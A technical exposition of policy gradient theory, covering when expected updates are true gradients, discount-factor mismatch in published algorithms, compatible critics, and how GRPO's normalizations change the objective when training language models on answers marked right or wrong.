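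State visits still depend on θ, which matters for the symmetry test. The derivative of the gradient's θ₁ component with respect to θ₂ is 0.056 and comes from the action value in state 1. The derivative of the θ₂ component with respect to θ₁ is also 0.056, but it comes from the number of visits to state 2. Changing how an algorithm weights either quantity can make the two derivatives unequal.

*Policy Gradient Methods* states the undiscounted theorem with d rescaled to add up to 1, so that d gives the share of time spent in each state. This makes the right-hand side the gradient of J divided by the average episode length. The chapter notes that the step size can absorb a constant of proportionality, but the average length here is 1 + σ(θ₁), which changes during training. At θ = (0, 0), the two cross-derivatives of the rescaled update are 0.042 and 0.028, and they would be equal if the update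 were a gradient. A learner that averages its updates per step over a large batch therefore always moves uphill on J in expectation, but its expected update isn't the gradient of any function.

### Tasks that never end

Without episodes, J is the long-run average reward per step, and d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s. The theorem keeps its form, but the action values now sum the differences between each later reward and J. Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998) first gave the formula for this setting in *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*, and pointed out that it is easier to estimate by simulation because it contains no derivatives of the steady-state probabilities.

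Differentiating the values as before gives, for every state s, ∇J = local term + average ∇V at the next state − ∇V(s). The extra step in this proof is to average the equation over states, weighted by d(s). Another transition under the policy leaves these weights unchanged, so the two ∇V terms cancel and only the local terms remain.

The two-state task becomes endless if the agent returns to state 1 whenever an episode would have ended. The average reward is then σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂)/(1 + σ(θ₁)), or 1/6 at θ = (0, 0), and the gradient is (0.056, 0.083). The θ₁ component is smaller because each trip to state 2 now uses a step that the agent could have spent trying again.

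The theorem still needs Sutton and colleagues' assumption that the starting state makes no difference in the long run. If an early choice led permanently into one of two loops with different rewards, the same θ could have two long-run averages. Marbach and Tsitsiklis require one state that the agent keeps returning to under every policy, and they exclude strictly periodic behaviour, even in the limit as the parameters go to extremes. They also require transition probabilities and rewards to vary smoothly with θ, with bounded first and second derivatives. The endless two-state task violates the condition on periodicity as σ(θ₁) approaches 1, because the agent then alternates between the two states. Keeping the probability of a1 between 0.01 and 0.99 would fix this. Baxter and Bartlett note that a similar assumption is mainly a convenience when studying one policy but is more restrictive during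 training, because the set of states the agent keeps visiting then cannot change with θ.

Even when J is fixed, the learner has to estimate the average reward that it subtracts, and this estimate depends on its past. Marbach and Tsitsiklis show that an error in the estimate biases the expected update. The agent subtracts the estimate once per step, and its actions affect how many steps it takes to return to state 1, so the error doesn't average out as it would with an ordinary baseline. In the endless two-state task, the correct expected update to θ₁ per return to state 1 is 0.083, but it becomes 0.125 if the estimate is 0 instead of 1/6. Two learners with the same θ can therefore have different expected updates. Marbach and Tsitsiklis prove that the gradient of J still converges to zero with suitable step sizes, though the proof is longer than for ordinary stochastic gradient methods.

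Discounting the action values in a task that never ends brings the derivative of the state distribution back. If the discount is β, Baxter and Bartlett split the gradient of the average reward into two parts:

∇J = (1 − β) × (change in visits × discounted values) + β × (visits × change in transition probabilities × discounted values).

At β = 0.9, the θ₁ component of 0.056 is the sum of 0.004 and 0.052. Their algorithm estimates the 0.052 term, without the factor β, and omits the 0.004 term. The bias disappears as β approaches 1, but the estimates become noisier.

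### Learned value estimates

The theorem uses the true action values, which the learner doesn't have. REINFORCE replaces them with sampled returns, which are correct on average but noisy. Actor–critic methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate the values, and use its estimates to update the policy (the actor). This reduces the noise, but the expected update may no longer equal ∇J.

Suppose an actor–critic learner in the episodic two-state task evaluates a1 in state 1 using the critic's estimate, c, of the value of state 2. The θ₁ component of the expected update is then 0.225c, which is correct when c = 0.5. A new critic with c = 0 gives a component of 0, the same mistake as counting only immediate rewards, and a negative c would teach the agent to avoid state 2. J is unchanged, but the expected update depends on both θ and the critic's parameters, which reflect earlier training.

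A learned value can also serve as a baseline without causing bias if the learner subtracts it from the full sampled return. Bias arises when the learner uses the estimate to evaluate the action. *Policy Gradient Methods* notes that this use would cause bias even if the critic learned from complete returns.

Sutton and colleagues found conditions under which a critic with errors still gives the exact gradient. Let f_w(s, a) be the critic's estimate, with parameters w. Its features must be compatible with the policy, meaning that

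∇_w f_w(s, a) = ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s).

The critic must also be at a stationary point of its average squared error, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state and takes each action. The remaining errors are then uncorrelated with the critic's features. Those features are also the policy's log-derivatives, so the errors cancel out of the policy gradient.

A variant of the two-state task shows the cancellation. One parameter θ now controls both states, so J = γσ(θ)² and its slope at θ = 0 is 0.225. A compatible critic then has a single weight, which is its estimate of how much better a1 is than a2 in either state. The true differences are 0.45 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. When the states are weighted by their visits, 1 and 0.45, the best fit is (1 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 1)/1.45 ≈ 0.62, which is wrong in both states. The expected update is still 1.45 × 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.225, the slope of J.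 If the critic weighted the two states equally, its estimate would be 0.725 and the update would be 0.263.

For a softmax policy built from linear features, a compatible critic is linear in the same features, shifted so that its estimates average to zero in each state, and so it estimates advantages. Sutton and colleagues credit John Tsitsiklis with the remark that linear critics may be the only ones that meet the compatibility condition. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, also show that the actor's parameters determine a set of features that the critic should cover. Sutton and colleagues prove that ∇J converges to zero with a compatible critic and suitable step sizes. Their proof assumes exact expected updates and a critic refitted to every new policy, whereas in ordinary training the critic always lags somewhat behind the policy.

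These conditions matter in practice, because a critic can have suitable features for the true values and still give the actor wrong updates. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses an agent that tries to hold a moving quantity near zero while a second quantity, which it can't observe, pushes the first. The policy has one parameter, the gain k, which sets how strongly the agent pushes back. The best k is 1.649, and its cost is only 10.4% above that of an ideal controller. But the expected actor–critic update is zero at k = 24.79, where the cost is 35% higher than at the best k.

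Gözel's critic uses quadratic features, and the true value functions are quadratic. But the critic takes only the observed quantity as input, and the hidden one keeps pushing that quantity away from zero. The fitted critic treats the resulting persistence as a property of the observed quantity itself, so it overestimates the cost of being far from zero. At the best k, the curvature of its value estimate is 16.7 instead of 1.11. A critic that takes both quantities as input gives the true gradient, which is zero at the best k.

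In simulation, Gözel started six runs at the best k, and all six moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. The averaged update reached 6.0 over the same period. Gözel doesn't claim that the runs would eventually reach 24.79. In deep reinforcement-learning experiments, giving the agent a memory of past observations didn't solve the problem, but using more steps of actual reward before relying on the critic did.

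## The same task with the discount factor left out of the update

The policy gradient theorem weights a visit to a state at step t by γᵗ. A program that estimates the gradient from sampled episodes should therefore multiply the update from step t by γᵗ, in addition to discounting the rewards inside the return. The pseudocode in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes this factor, but many programs leave it out. For example, the sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step but gives every step of the episode the same weight in the loss.

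Leaving the factor out has a practical advantage. When γ = 0.99, the factor γ^t is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500, so a learner that includes it learns almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that the factor was missing from several popular algorithms whose inventors had called their estimates unbiased. He left open whether the resulting update was the gradient of some other function. Nota and Thomas proved in 2020 that in general it isn't, and their October 2026 revision corrects some details but keeps the result.

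### A closed loop with a net gain

Their proof uses the two-state task, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 by choosing a1 twice and J(θ) = γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). The choice in state 1 comes at step 0, where γᵗ = 1, so the θ₁ component of the update stays the same. The choice in state 2 comes at step 1, so the θ₂ component loses a factor of γ. Writing σ′ for the slope of the sigmoid, the expected update is

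F(θ) = (γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

When γ = 0.9 and θ = (0, 0), the update is (0.1125, 0.125) instead of the correct (0.1125, 0.1125). Its first component is from the gradient of the discounted return, and its second is from the gradient of the undiscounted return, σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂).

The derivative of F's first component with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the derivative of its second component with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive at every θ if γ is below 1. F then fails the symmetry test everywhere, so it isn't the gradient of any function, even on a small patch of the parameter space.

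A walk around a square makes the problem visible. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing a1 in states 1 and 2. If F were the gradient of a height function, raising p by a small amount would add γq times that amount to the height, and raising q would add p times the amount. Start with both probabilities at 0.25 and change one at a time, with γ = 0.9:

| Part of the walk | Gain without γᵗ | Gain with γᵗ |
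|---|---|---|
| p rises to 0.75 while q = 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| q rises to 0.75 while p = 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.3375 |
| p falls to 0.25 while q = 0.75 | −0.3375 | −0.3375 |
| q falls to 0.25 while p = 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.1125 |
| Total | 0.025 | 0 |

Without the factor, the walker returns to the starting point 0.025 higher, and every further lap adds another 0.025. No height function allows that.

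Both components of F are always positive, so the learner keeps raising both probabilities and approaches the best policy. It would never go around this square. F also points in the direction of a gradient, because it equals σ(θ₁)^(1−γ) times the gradient of σ(θ₁)^γ σ(θ₂). It fails the symmetry test only because the multiplier varies, as with the updates averaged per step. Nota and Thomas mention temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train critics, as another method that can fail the test and still reach a good solution. Its expected update isn't generally a gradient, but the method converges under standard conditions if the critic is linear.

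### State weights that depend on θ

A lemma in the same paper shows where the asymmetry comes from. The gradient of J is a weighted sum of the value gradients ∇V(s), where the weight on each state is the probability of starting there. These weights don't contain θ. Leaving out γᵗ gives a similar sum with different weights:

F(θ) = Σ_s w(s) ∇V(s), where w(s) = (probability of starting in s) + (1 − γ) × (expected number of later visits to s).

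We can check the weights by unrolling ∇V(s) as before into local terms, where a term k steps ahead has weight γᵏ. The local term at step 2 receives γ² from step 0, (1 − γ)γ from step 1 and 1 − γ from step 2. These add up to 1, as they should if every step counts equally.

In the two-state task, w is 1 for state 1 and (1 − γ)σ(θ₁) for state 2, which is 0.05 at θ = (0, 0). F would be the gradient of the weighted sum of the values if the weights were constant, but the weight on state 2 increases with θ₁ at a rate of 0.025, and the value of state 2 increases with θ₂ at a rate of 0.25. The two cross-derivatives therefore differ by the product of these rates, 0.00625. No other term cancels this difference, because θ₂ doesn't affect how often the agent reaches state 2.

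Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, found that applying the same weights to the discounted values themselves gives the undiscounted return for every γ. In the two-state task, the weighted sum is 1 × 0.225 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25, the probability of choosing a1 twice. We can therefore write the undiscounted return as a decoupled objective D(φ, θ), where φ determines the weights and θ determines the discounted values. F is the gradient of D with respect to θ only. The learner omits the gradient with respect to φ, which is (0.0125, 0) here. Adding it to F gives the full undiscounted gradient, (0.125, 0.125).

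The omitted part contains the factor 1 − γ, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1. Nota proves that if the learner raises γ towards 1 quickly enough as its step size falls, the gradient of the undiscounted return converges to zero, as it would under ordinary gradient ascent.

### A learner that approaches the worst policy

The two-state learner still reaches the best policy. Nota and Thomas construct another task in which leaving out γᵗ leads to the worst one. A single parameter θ sets the probability p of choosing a1 in every state. The agent makes two choices that affect its rewards:

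| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | +1 | −1 |
| Second choice | −2, then +100 | +2, then −100 |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts towards the discounted return, which is J₀ = 2p − 1. The undiscounted return is J₁ = 198p − 99. Both are highest when the agent always chooses a1.

At the first choice, the reward for a1 is 2 higher than for a2, which contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update. The correct update includes nothing else, because γᵗ is 0 at every later step. Without the factor, the update also includes the second choice. The action values there contain only immediate rewards, and the reward for a1 is 4 lower than for a2, so this choice contributes −4p(1 − p). The total is −2p(1 − p), which is negative at every finite θ.

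If the step sizes add up to infinity, exact updates therefore drive p towards 0. The two returns approach −1 and −99, the lowest any policy can get. This learner counts the second choice but ignores its main consequence, the 100. A completely short-sighted learner would ignore the second choice altogether, and a far-sighted one would take the 100 into account.

This update has a single parameter and is the slope of a fixed function, 1 − 2p, which is the average sum of the first two rewards. It therefore passes the symmetry test, so the bad outcome must have another cause.

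Discounting can also make a learner short-sighted, a familiar problem that occurs even with the correct gradient. In another of Nota and Thomas's tasks, with γ = 0.5, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 much later. It learns to take the 1, which maximizes its objective, the discounted return, but gives the worst undiscounted return.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks give similar examples at 0.99 or higher. For instance, the second choice could come 100 steps after the first, and the reward of ±100 another 500 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the slope of the discounted return is about +1.0p(1 − p), but the update without γᵗ is about −0.7p(1 − p). The learner again approaches the policy that is worst by both measures.

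### Eight published algorithms

To find out how researchers describe this update, Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular open-source library. The algorithms were A3C, ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All eight leave the explicit discount factor out of the policy update, but only one of their papers mentions this.

Nota and Thomas found false statements about the gradient in the A3C and ACKTR papers. The A3C paper, for example, says that the log-derivative times the discounted return from step t is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that return's expectation. Nota and Thomas found the wording of several other papers misleading, though not strictly false.

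The SAC paper makes a different mistake when it cites Thomas for the idea that methods without the factor maximize the average reward per step. Thomas argued that these updates suit the average-reward setting better because they weight states by how often the agent visits them, regardless of when. But the proof covers only a restricted set of tasks that never end. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, describe the restriction as a strong assumption that the policy doesn't affect the state distribution. The average-reward interpretation makes little sense for tasks with episodes, because in Thomas's formulation the agent eventually stays in an end state where it earns nothing, whatever its policy.

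The 2026 revision states the theorem's limits. The theorem covers the expected update summed over an episode, with samples from the current policy and exact action values. Several of the eight algorithms also reuse old data, add an entropy bonus or rescale the gradient, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those complete updates are gradients. PPO and TRPO build a surrogate objective from each batch, and that surrogate has a gradient while the batch stays fixed. The theorem shows only that F *need not* be a gradient. F is still a gradient in one-step tasks, for example, because γᵗ is always 1 there and leaving it out changes nothing.

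### Separate parameters for every state

Methods without the factor work well in many applications, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. Results for tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state, give part of the answer. Laroche and Tachet des Combes studied tabular updates with arbitrary state weights in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021). They agree that such an update isn't generally a gradient, but they prove that exact updates never lower the value of any state. The values converge to the optimum if, for every state, the step size times the weight sums to infinity over the updates. Otherwise, convergence to the optimum isn't guaranteed.

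This works because an update in one state changes the policy only in that state. Increasing the probability of an action with a positive advantage raises the value of that state and never lowers the value of the states that lead to it. A larger weight speeds up the improvement but doesn't change its direction.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, apply this result to the update without γᵗ, averaged per step. They prove that the discounted return converges to its maximum for tabular policies, with exact updates and any constant step size. For episodic tasks, they assume that episodes are certain to end and that every nonterminal state has some chance of being the starting state. The second assumption keeps the weight on each state from approaching zero as the policy changes.

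The task with the bad outcome falls outside this result because both choices share a parameter. With separate parameters, the same learner would pick a1 first and a2 second. It would earn the maximum discounted return of 1 and an undiscounted return of −97, which is the usual result of short-sightedness. With a shared parameter, making a1 more likely at the first choice also makes it more likely at the second. If the second choice has weight w, the update is (2 − 4w)p(1 − p), so its sign depends on whether w is below one half. The correct weight is 0, but leaving out γᵗ makes it 1.

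Laroche and Tachet des Combes accept that the counterexample applies to their updates too. They conjecture that neural networks are flexible enough to avoid such conflicts by treating different states differently. Flexibility wouldn't help if two states looked identical to the agent, and Nota and Thomas point out that incomplete observations reliably cause this kind of sharing.

Sharing a parameter across states doesn't always do harm, however. Wang and colleagues tested an agent that had to find a corner of a windy 4 × 4 grid, with one parameter controlling its policy in every square. The update without γᵗ reached the same best value as the correct update, and reached it faster.

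For a tabular softmax policy with one best action in each state, the shortfall from the best return eventually falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates, with or without γᵗ in the update. If both updates are averages over visits and use the same step size, the shortfall without γᵗ divided by the shortfall with it eventually equals an average over all states. The quantity averaged is the state's share of the best policy's discounted visits divided by its share of the undiscounted visits. If the average is above 1, the update with γᵗ is eventually faster, and if it is below 1, the update without γᵗ is.

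Suppose there are two states, and the best policy spends 90% of its time in the first and 10% in the second. The second tends to come late, so discounting changes the shares to 95% and 5%. The ratios of the discounted shares to the original ones are 1.06 and 0.5, which average 0.78, so leaving out the discount factor makes the eventual shortfall 22% smaller. The correct update, which includes the factor, is slower because it gives even less weight to a state the agent already visits rarely. If the rare state tended to come early, the correct update would be faster.

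### When γ is close to 1

For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker result. They bound the distance between the discounted and undiscounted state distributions by a constant times 1 − γ. If the policy's derivatives are bounded, the gap between the two update directions has a similar bound. They then show that a learner that omits the discount factor keeps returning to points where the correct gradient is small, on the order of 1 − γ, provided the objective is smooth and the steps are small enough.

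The constants can be large in tasks with long episodes. Suppose we know only that, from any state and under any policy, at least half of the episodes end within 100 steps. The bound on the distance between the state distributions is then 400(1 − γ), or 4 when γ = 0.99. This distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative unless γ is above 0.995.

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy either, because in the task with the bad outcome the correct gradient also goes to zero as the agent approaches the worst policy.

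### Putting the factor back

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of restoring the factor in PPO, a widely used actor–critic algorithm. They used 12 tasks that combined simulated robots with different discount factors. PPO did better without the factor in 8 of them, even when they measured performance by the discounted return.

They suspected that late steps help train the network's internal features, which early steps also use. To test this, they gave the network a second policy output and trained it on the part of the update that the factor removes. This output didn't control the robot, so it could help mainly through the layers that both outputs shared. Adding it improved on the corrected version in all 8 tasks, and in 5 the result roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training.

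They then made the late steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, which at γ = 0.95 happens after 59 steps. Those rewards hardly affect the discounted return. Ordinary PPO now did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of the 12 tasks. This fits the theory, since leaving out the factor can do a lot of harm when the best behaviour differs between early and late steps, but does little harm when it is the same throughout.

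Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, propose a correction that wastes less data. They weight each visit to a state by the average of γᵗ over all the agent's visits to that state, rather than by that visit's own γᵗ. If γ = 0.99 and the agent visits a state at steps 0 and 100, both visits get a weight of 0.68 instead of 1 and 0.37, up to a constant scale. The average correction is the ratio of the discounted to the undiscounted state distribution, so it gives the true gradient with less noise. They train another network to estimate this ratio. In a small two-state task, the uncorrected learner settled on a suboptimal policy and the corrected one found the best policy. On standard benchmarks, their method matched or outperformed the original algorithms.

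Many practitioners don't need a correction to the discounted gradient, because they judge their agents by the undiscounted return. For them, the bias comes from the discount inside the action values, and they accept it because discounting reduces noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO for the undiscounted return with five discount factors from 0.95 to 1, the best one was always below 1.

Setting γ = 1 removes the mismatch, since γᵗ is then always 1. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, note that recent work on training language models does this. Without a discount, though, J may not be smooth if episodes can go on forever. In one of their examples, an agent that always stays where it is earns 0, but an agent with any fixed chance of leaving eventually leaves and earns −1, so J jumps at the policy that never leaves. Lee and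 Ryu prove that if total rewards are finite, such jumps can occur only at policies that give some action zero probability. A softmax policy with finite parameters gives every action a positive probability, and for such policies they prove an undiscounted version of the policy gradient theorem.

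## Language models trained on answers marked right or wrong

Developers of language models can avoid the discounting mismatch by setting γ = 1, but they often rescale the update in other ways, some of which change the function that training maximizes.

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, so the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then repeats a loop that Davis and Recht set out in four steps:

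1. Pick a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. Sample M answers from the current model.
3. Mark the answers and turn the marks into weights, one per answer.
4. Multiply the log-derivative of each answer by its weight, and move the parameters along the average.

Let p be the probability that the current model answers a given prompt correctly. If the marking rule stays the same, p depends only on θ, and the average of p over the prompts is J(θ). A survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treats all policy-gradient methods for language models as ways of optimizing this J. Davis and Recht show that the weights in step 3 can change the objective from J to a related function.

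### How the weights determine the function

Suppose the weight of an answer depends only on its own mark and on how many of the other M − 1 answers are right. If s of the others are right, let the weight be b_s for a right answer and a_s for a wrong one. The other answers are independent of this one, so for any given s we can treat b_s and a_s as ordinary rewards. The log-derivative trick then gives an average of b_s∇p + a_s∇(1 − p), which is (b_s − a_s)∇p. Averaging over s gives

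expected update = w(p)∇p, where w(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) × (probability that s of the other answers are right).

This probability depends only on p and M. By the chain rule, ∇h(p) = h′(p)∇p, so the expected update is the gradient of h(p) for any h whose slope is w. Such an h always exists because p is a single number, so we can integrate w over it. The same argument works for any other weight that depends only on the prompt's own p. Over the whole collection, the expected update is the gradient of the average of h(p). That average is a fixed function of θ, even though the prompts share the parameters of one network.

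REINFORCE gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so w = 1 and h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages the log-derivatives of the right ones, or skips the prompt if there are none. A right answer has weight M/(s + 1), and the sum is w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p. As M grows, this approaches 1/p, so h approaches log p. Davis and Recht note that a trainer can do exact gradient ascent on log p by sampling until the model has produced a chosen number of right answers. At p = 0.01, each right answer would take 100 attempts on average.

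### GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm in 2024. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls it a cornerstone of training language models to reason. GRPO subtracts the average mark of a group of answers from each answer's mark, then divides by the group's standard deviation, or spread. It doesn't need a critic because the group's average serves as the baseline.

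In a very large group, the average mark is p and the spread of the 0-or-1 marks is √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then the average of

(mark − p)/√(p(1 − p)) × ∇log π_θ(answer).

The average of the mark times the log-derivative is ∇p. Subtracting p makes no difference on average, because p is a baseline. The expected update is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). To find h, differentiate 2 arcsin √p:

d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

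So in the large-group limit, h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

In a finite group, the spread depends on which answers the model happened to give. If s of the other answers are right, a right answer belongs to a group with s + 1 right answers, and a wrong answer to a group with s. Substituting the averages and spreads of those groups into GRPO's weights gives

b_s − a_s = √((M − s − 1)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(M − s)).

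Groups in which every answer has the same mark contribute nothing. Averaging this expression over s gives the GRPO rows below:

| Method | w at p = 0.01 | w at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Rejection sampling, large-group limit | 100 | 2 |
| GRPO, 2 answers | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| GRPO, 64 answers | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, large-group limit | 10.05 | 2 |

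In the limit of large groups, GRPO multiplies a prompt's gradient by about 10 if the model gets the prompt right 1% of the time, and by 2 if it gets it right half the time. With 8 answers the two multipliers are much closer, because no answer's weight can exceed √7 ≈ 2.6. With 2 answers, GRPO has the same expected update as REINFORCE. A group then contributes to the update only if one answer is right, with weight +1, and the other is wrong, with weight −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that groups of two amount to pairwise comparisons. Programs also add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant makes h more like p.

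The result depends on answers being marked only right or wrong. If an answer can also earn half a mark, a model that always earns half has the same average mark as one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the first has a spread of 0 and the second a spread of 0.5. The weight is then no longer a function of the average mark, and in general no h exists.

### What the choice of h affects

The step depends on both the multiplier w and ∇p, which also varies with p. In the two-action task, ∇p is p(1 − p), so a REINFORCE step is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. A GRPO step in the large-group limit has size √(p(1 − p)), so the ratio is only about 5. Moving from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes about 20 units of time with the exact GRPO update, compared with 108 when following the slope of p and fewer than 6 when following the slope of log p.

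With one prompt, the same policy maximizes every increasing h. Davis and Recht add that this holds for many prompts if the model is flexible enough to get them all right. They see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself, though they expect the best choice to vary by task. Any smooth h can be approximated by setting b_s − a_s to the slope of h at s/(M − 1). For example, if GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, h would be close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

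If the model can't answer every prompt correctly, the policy that training settles on can depend on h. Suppose the model can't distinguish between four prompts, and the right answer is A for three of them and B for the fourth. Let u be the probability that it answers A rather than B. The average of p is highest at u = 1, where the model gets 75% of the prompts right. The average of log p is highest at u = 0.75, where it gets 62.5% right, so exact rejection sampling would settle on a less accurate policy. GRPO's multiplier is the same at p and 1 − p, so the three prompts outweigh the fourth, and in the large-group limit GRPO would go to u = 1.

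### One spread for the whole batch

GRPO computes a separate spread for each prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that reinforcement-learning programs typically compute the spread over a whole batch instead. Suppose each prompt keeps its own baseline, but the program divides every weight by one batch-wide spread s, where s² is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) over the prompts. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and assumes a batch so large that the measured baselines and spread equal their true values.

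With two prompts, the expected update is proportional to ∇(p₁ + p₂)/s. For simplicity, we can treat p₁ and p₂ as the parameters, so the update is (1/s, 1/s). The derivative of 1/s with respect to p_i is −(1 − 2p_i)/(4s³). At p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.5, s is 0.453, the derivative of the second component with respect to p₁ is about −1.6, and the derivative of the first component with respect to p₂ is 0. These derivatives would have to be equal everywhere for the update to be a gradient, but they are equal only when p₁ = p₂, so the update isn't the gradient of any function. They differ because a change in the model's success on one prompt also rescales the update for the other.

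Since 1/s is positive, the update is still a positive multiple of ∇(p₁ + p₂), so a small enough step raises p₁ + p₂ wherever that gradient isn't zero. The same situation arose earlier with updates averaged per step.

With separate spreads, by contrast, GRPO follows the gradient of a fixed function but can lower the average success rate J. Suppose raising a shared parameter increases p₁ at a rate of 0.02 and lowers p₂ at a rate of 0.005, when p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.01. Raising the parameter would then increase p₁ + p₂ at a rate of 0.015. In the large-group limit, GRPO multiplies the two rates by 2 and 10.05, which gives 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so it lowers the parameter and J falls.

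### Why dividing by the spread can help

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias and removes the division by the spread. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing the step size. They analyse a softmax policy built from linear features, with one right answer per prompt, and prove that the curvature of p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Where the spread is small, p is therefore nearly linear in the parameters, so the longer step produced by dividing by the spread is safe.

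If prompts also don't interfere with one another, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than REINFORCE when the average spread during training is below 0.4. A single prompt has a spread below 0.4 when the model gets it right less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. This compares upper bounds, so it doesn't show that GRPO is always faster.

Ge and colleagues also trained models on two sets of mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, using a separate spread for each prompt worked better than using one spread for the whole batch or none. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the spreads differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

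The paper's variant, IS-GRPO, picks each prompt with probability proportional to its spread. If the update then divides by the same spread, the two factors cancel and leave a positive multiple of ∇J. The multiplier changes with θ, so this would be another update that climbs J but is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

DeepSeek has since dropped the division by the spread. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), each answer's weight is its mark minus the group average. Gong and colleagues show that, for a group of M answers, the expected update is (M − 1)/M times the true gradient, because each answer's own mark is part of the average. This factor is constant, so it only shortens the step. Subtracting the average of the other answers' marks instead removes the factor.

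### Dividing by answer length

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and DeepSeek's GRPO also divides that sum by the number of tokens. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this division makes the updates larger for short right answers and reduces the penalty on long wrong ones.

Davis and Recht's result doesn't cover this division, because the weight depends on more than the marks. If the weight were just the mark divided by the length, the expected update would be the gradient of a fixed function, the average reward per token. But GRPO first subtracts p from the mark, which, leaving the spread aside, adds a term equal to −p times the gradient of the average of 1/length. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if the baseline is multiplied by the plain log-derivative, and here it is multiplied by the log-derivative divided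 by the length. The extra term is one function times the gradient of another, so it generally fails the symmetry test.

The expected update can even lower p. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, each with its own logit:

| Answer | Probability | Weight | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1% | 0.99/1,000 | +0.000012 |
| Wrong, 10 tokens | 10% | −0.01/10 | −0.000082 |
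| Wrong, 100 tokens | 89% | −0.01/100 | +0.000070 |

The 100-token wrong answer has a negative weight, but it is less negative than the average weight, so its logit rises. It rises by more than the right answer's logit, and the probability of the right answer falls. These are exact averages, so sampling noise does not cause the fall. Dividing by the spread as well would only multiply all three changes by the same number. Without the division by length, the right answer's logit would rise and the other two would fall.

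*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes dividing by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and dropping the division by the spread. In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, although many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign of improved reasoning. The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. The paper also reports that all five open-source PPO programs it examined divide by length, although the formula for PPO doesn't. The division may come from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

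*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that training with 1/length weights was unstable for a base model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length, but stable for a model whose answers were more uniform in length.

Another common choice is to add up the terms for every token in the batch and divide by the total number of tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that long answers then dominate the loss. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that this method shifts the balance between right and wrong answers when their lengths differ, but it also criticizes giving each answer equal weight. Part of this imbalance is already in ∇J, which contains one term for every token of an answer. In a large batch, dividing by the total number of tokens is the same as dividing ∇J by the average answer length. Like the updates averaged per step in the two-step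 task, the resulting update increases J but generally isn't the gradient of any function.

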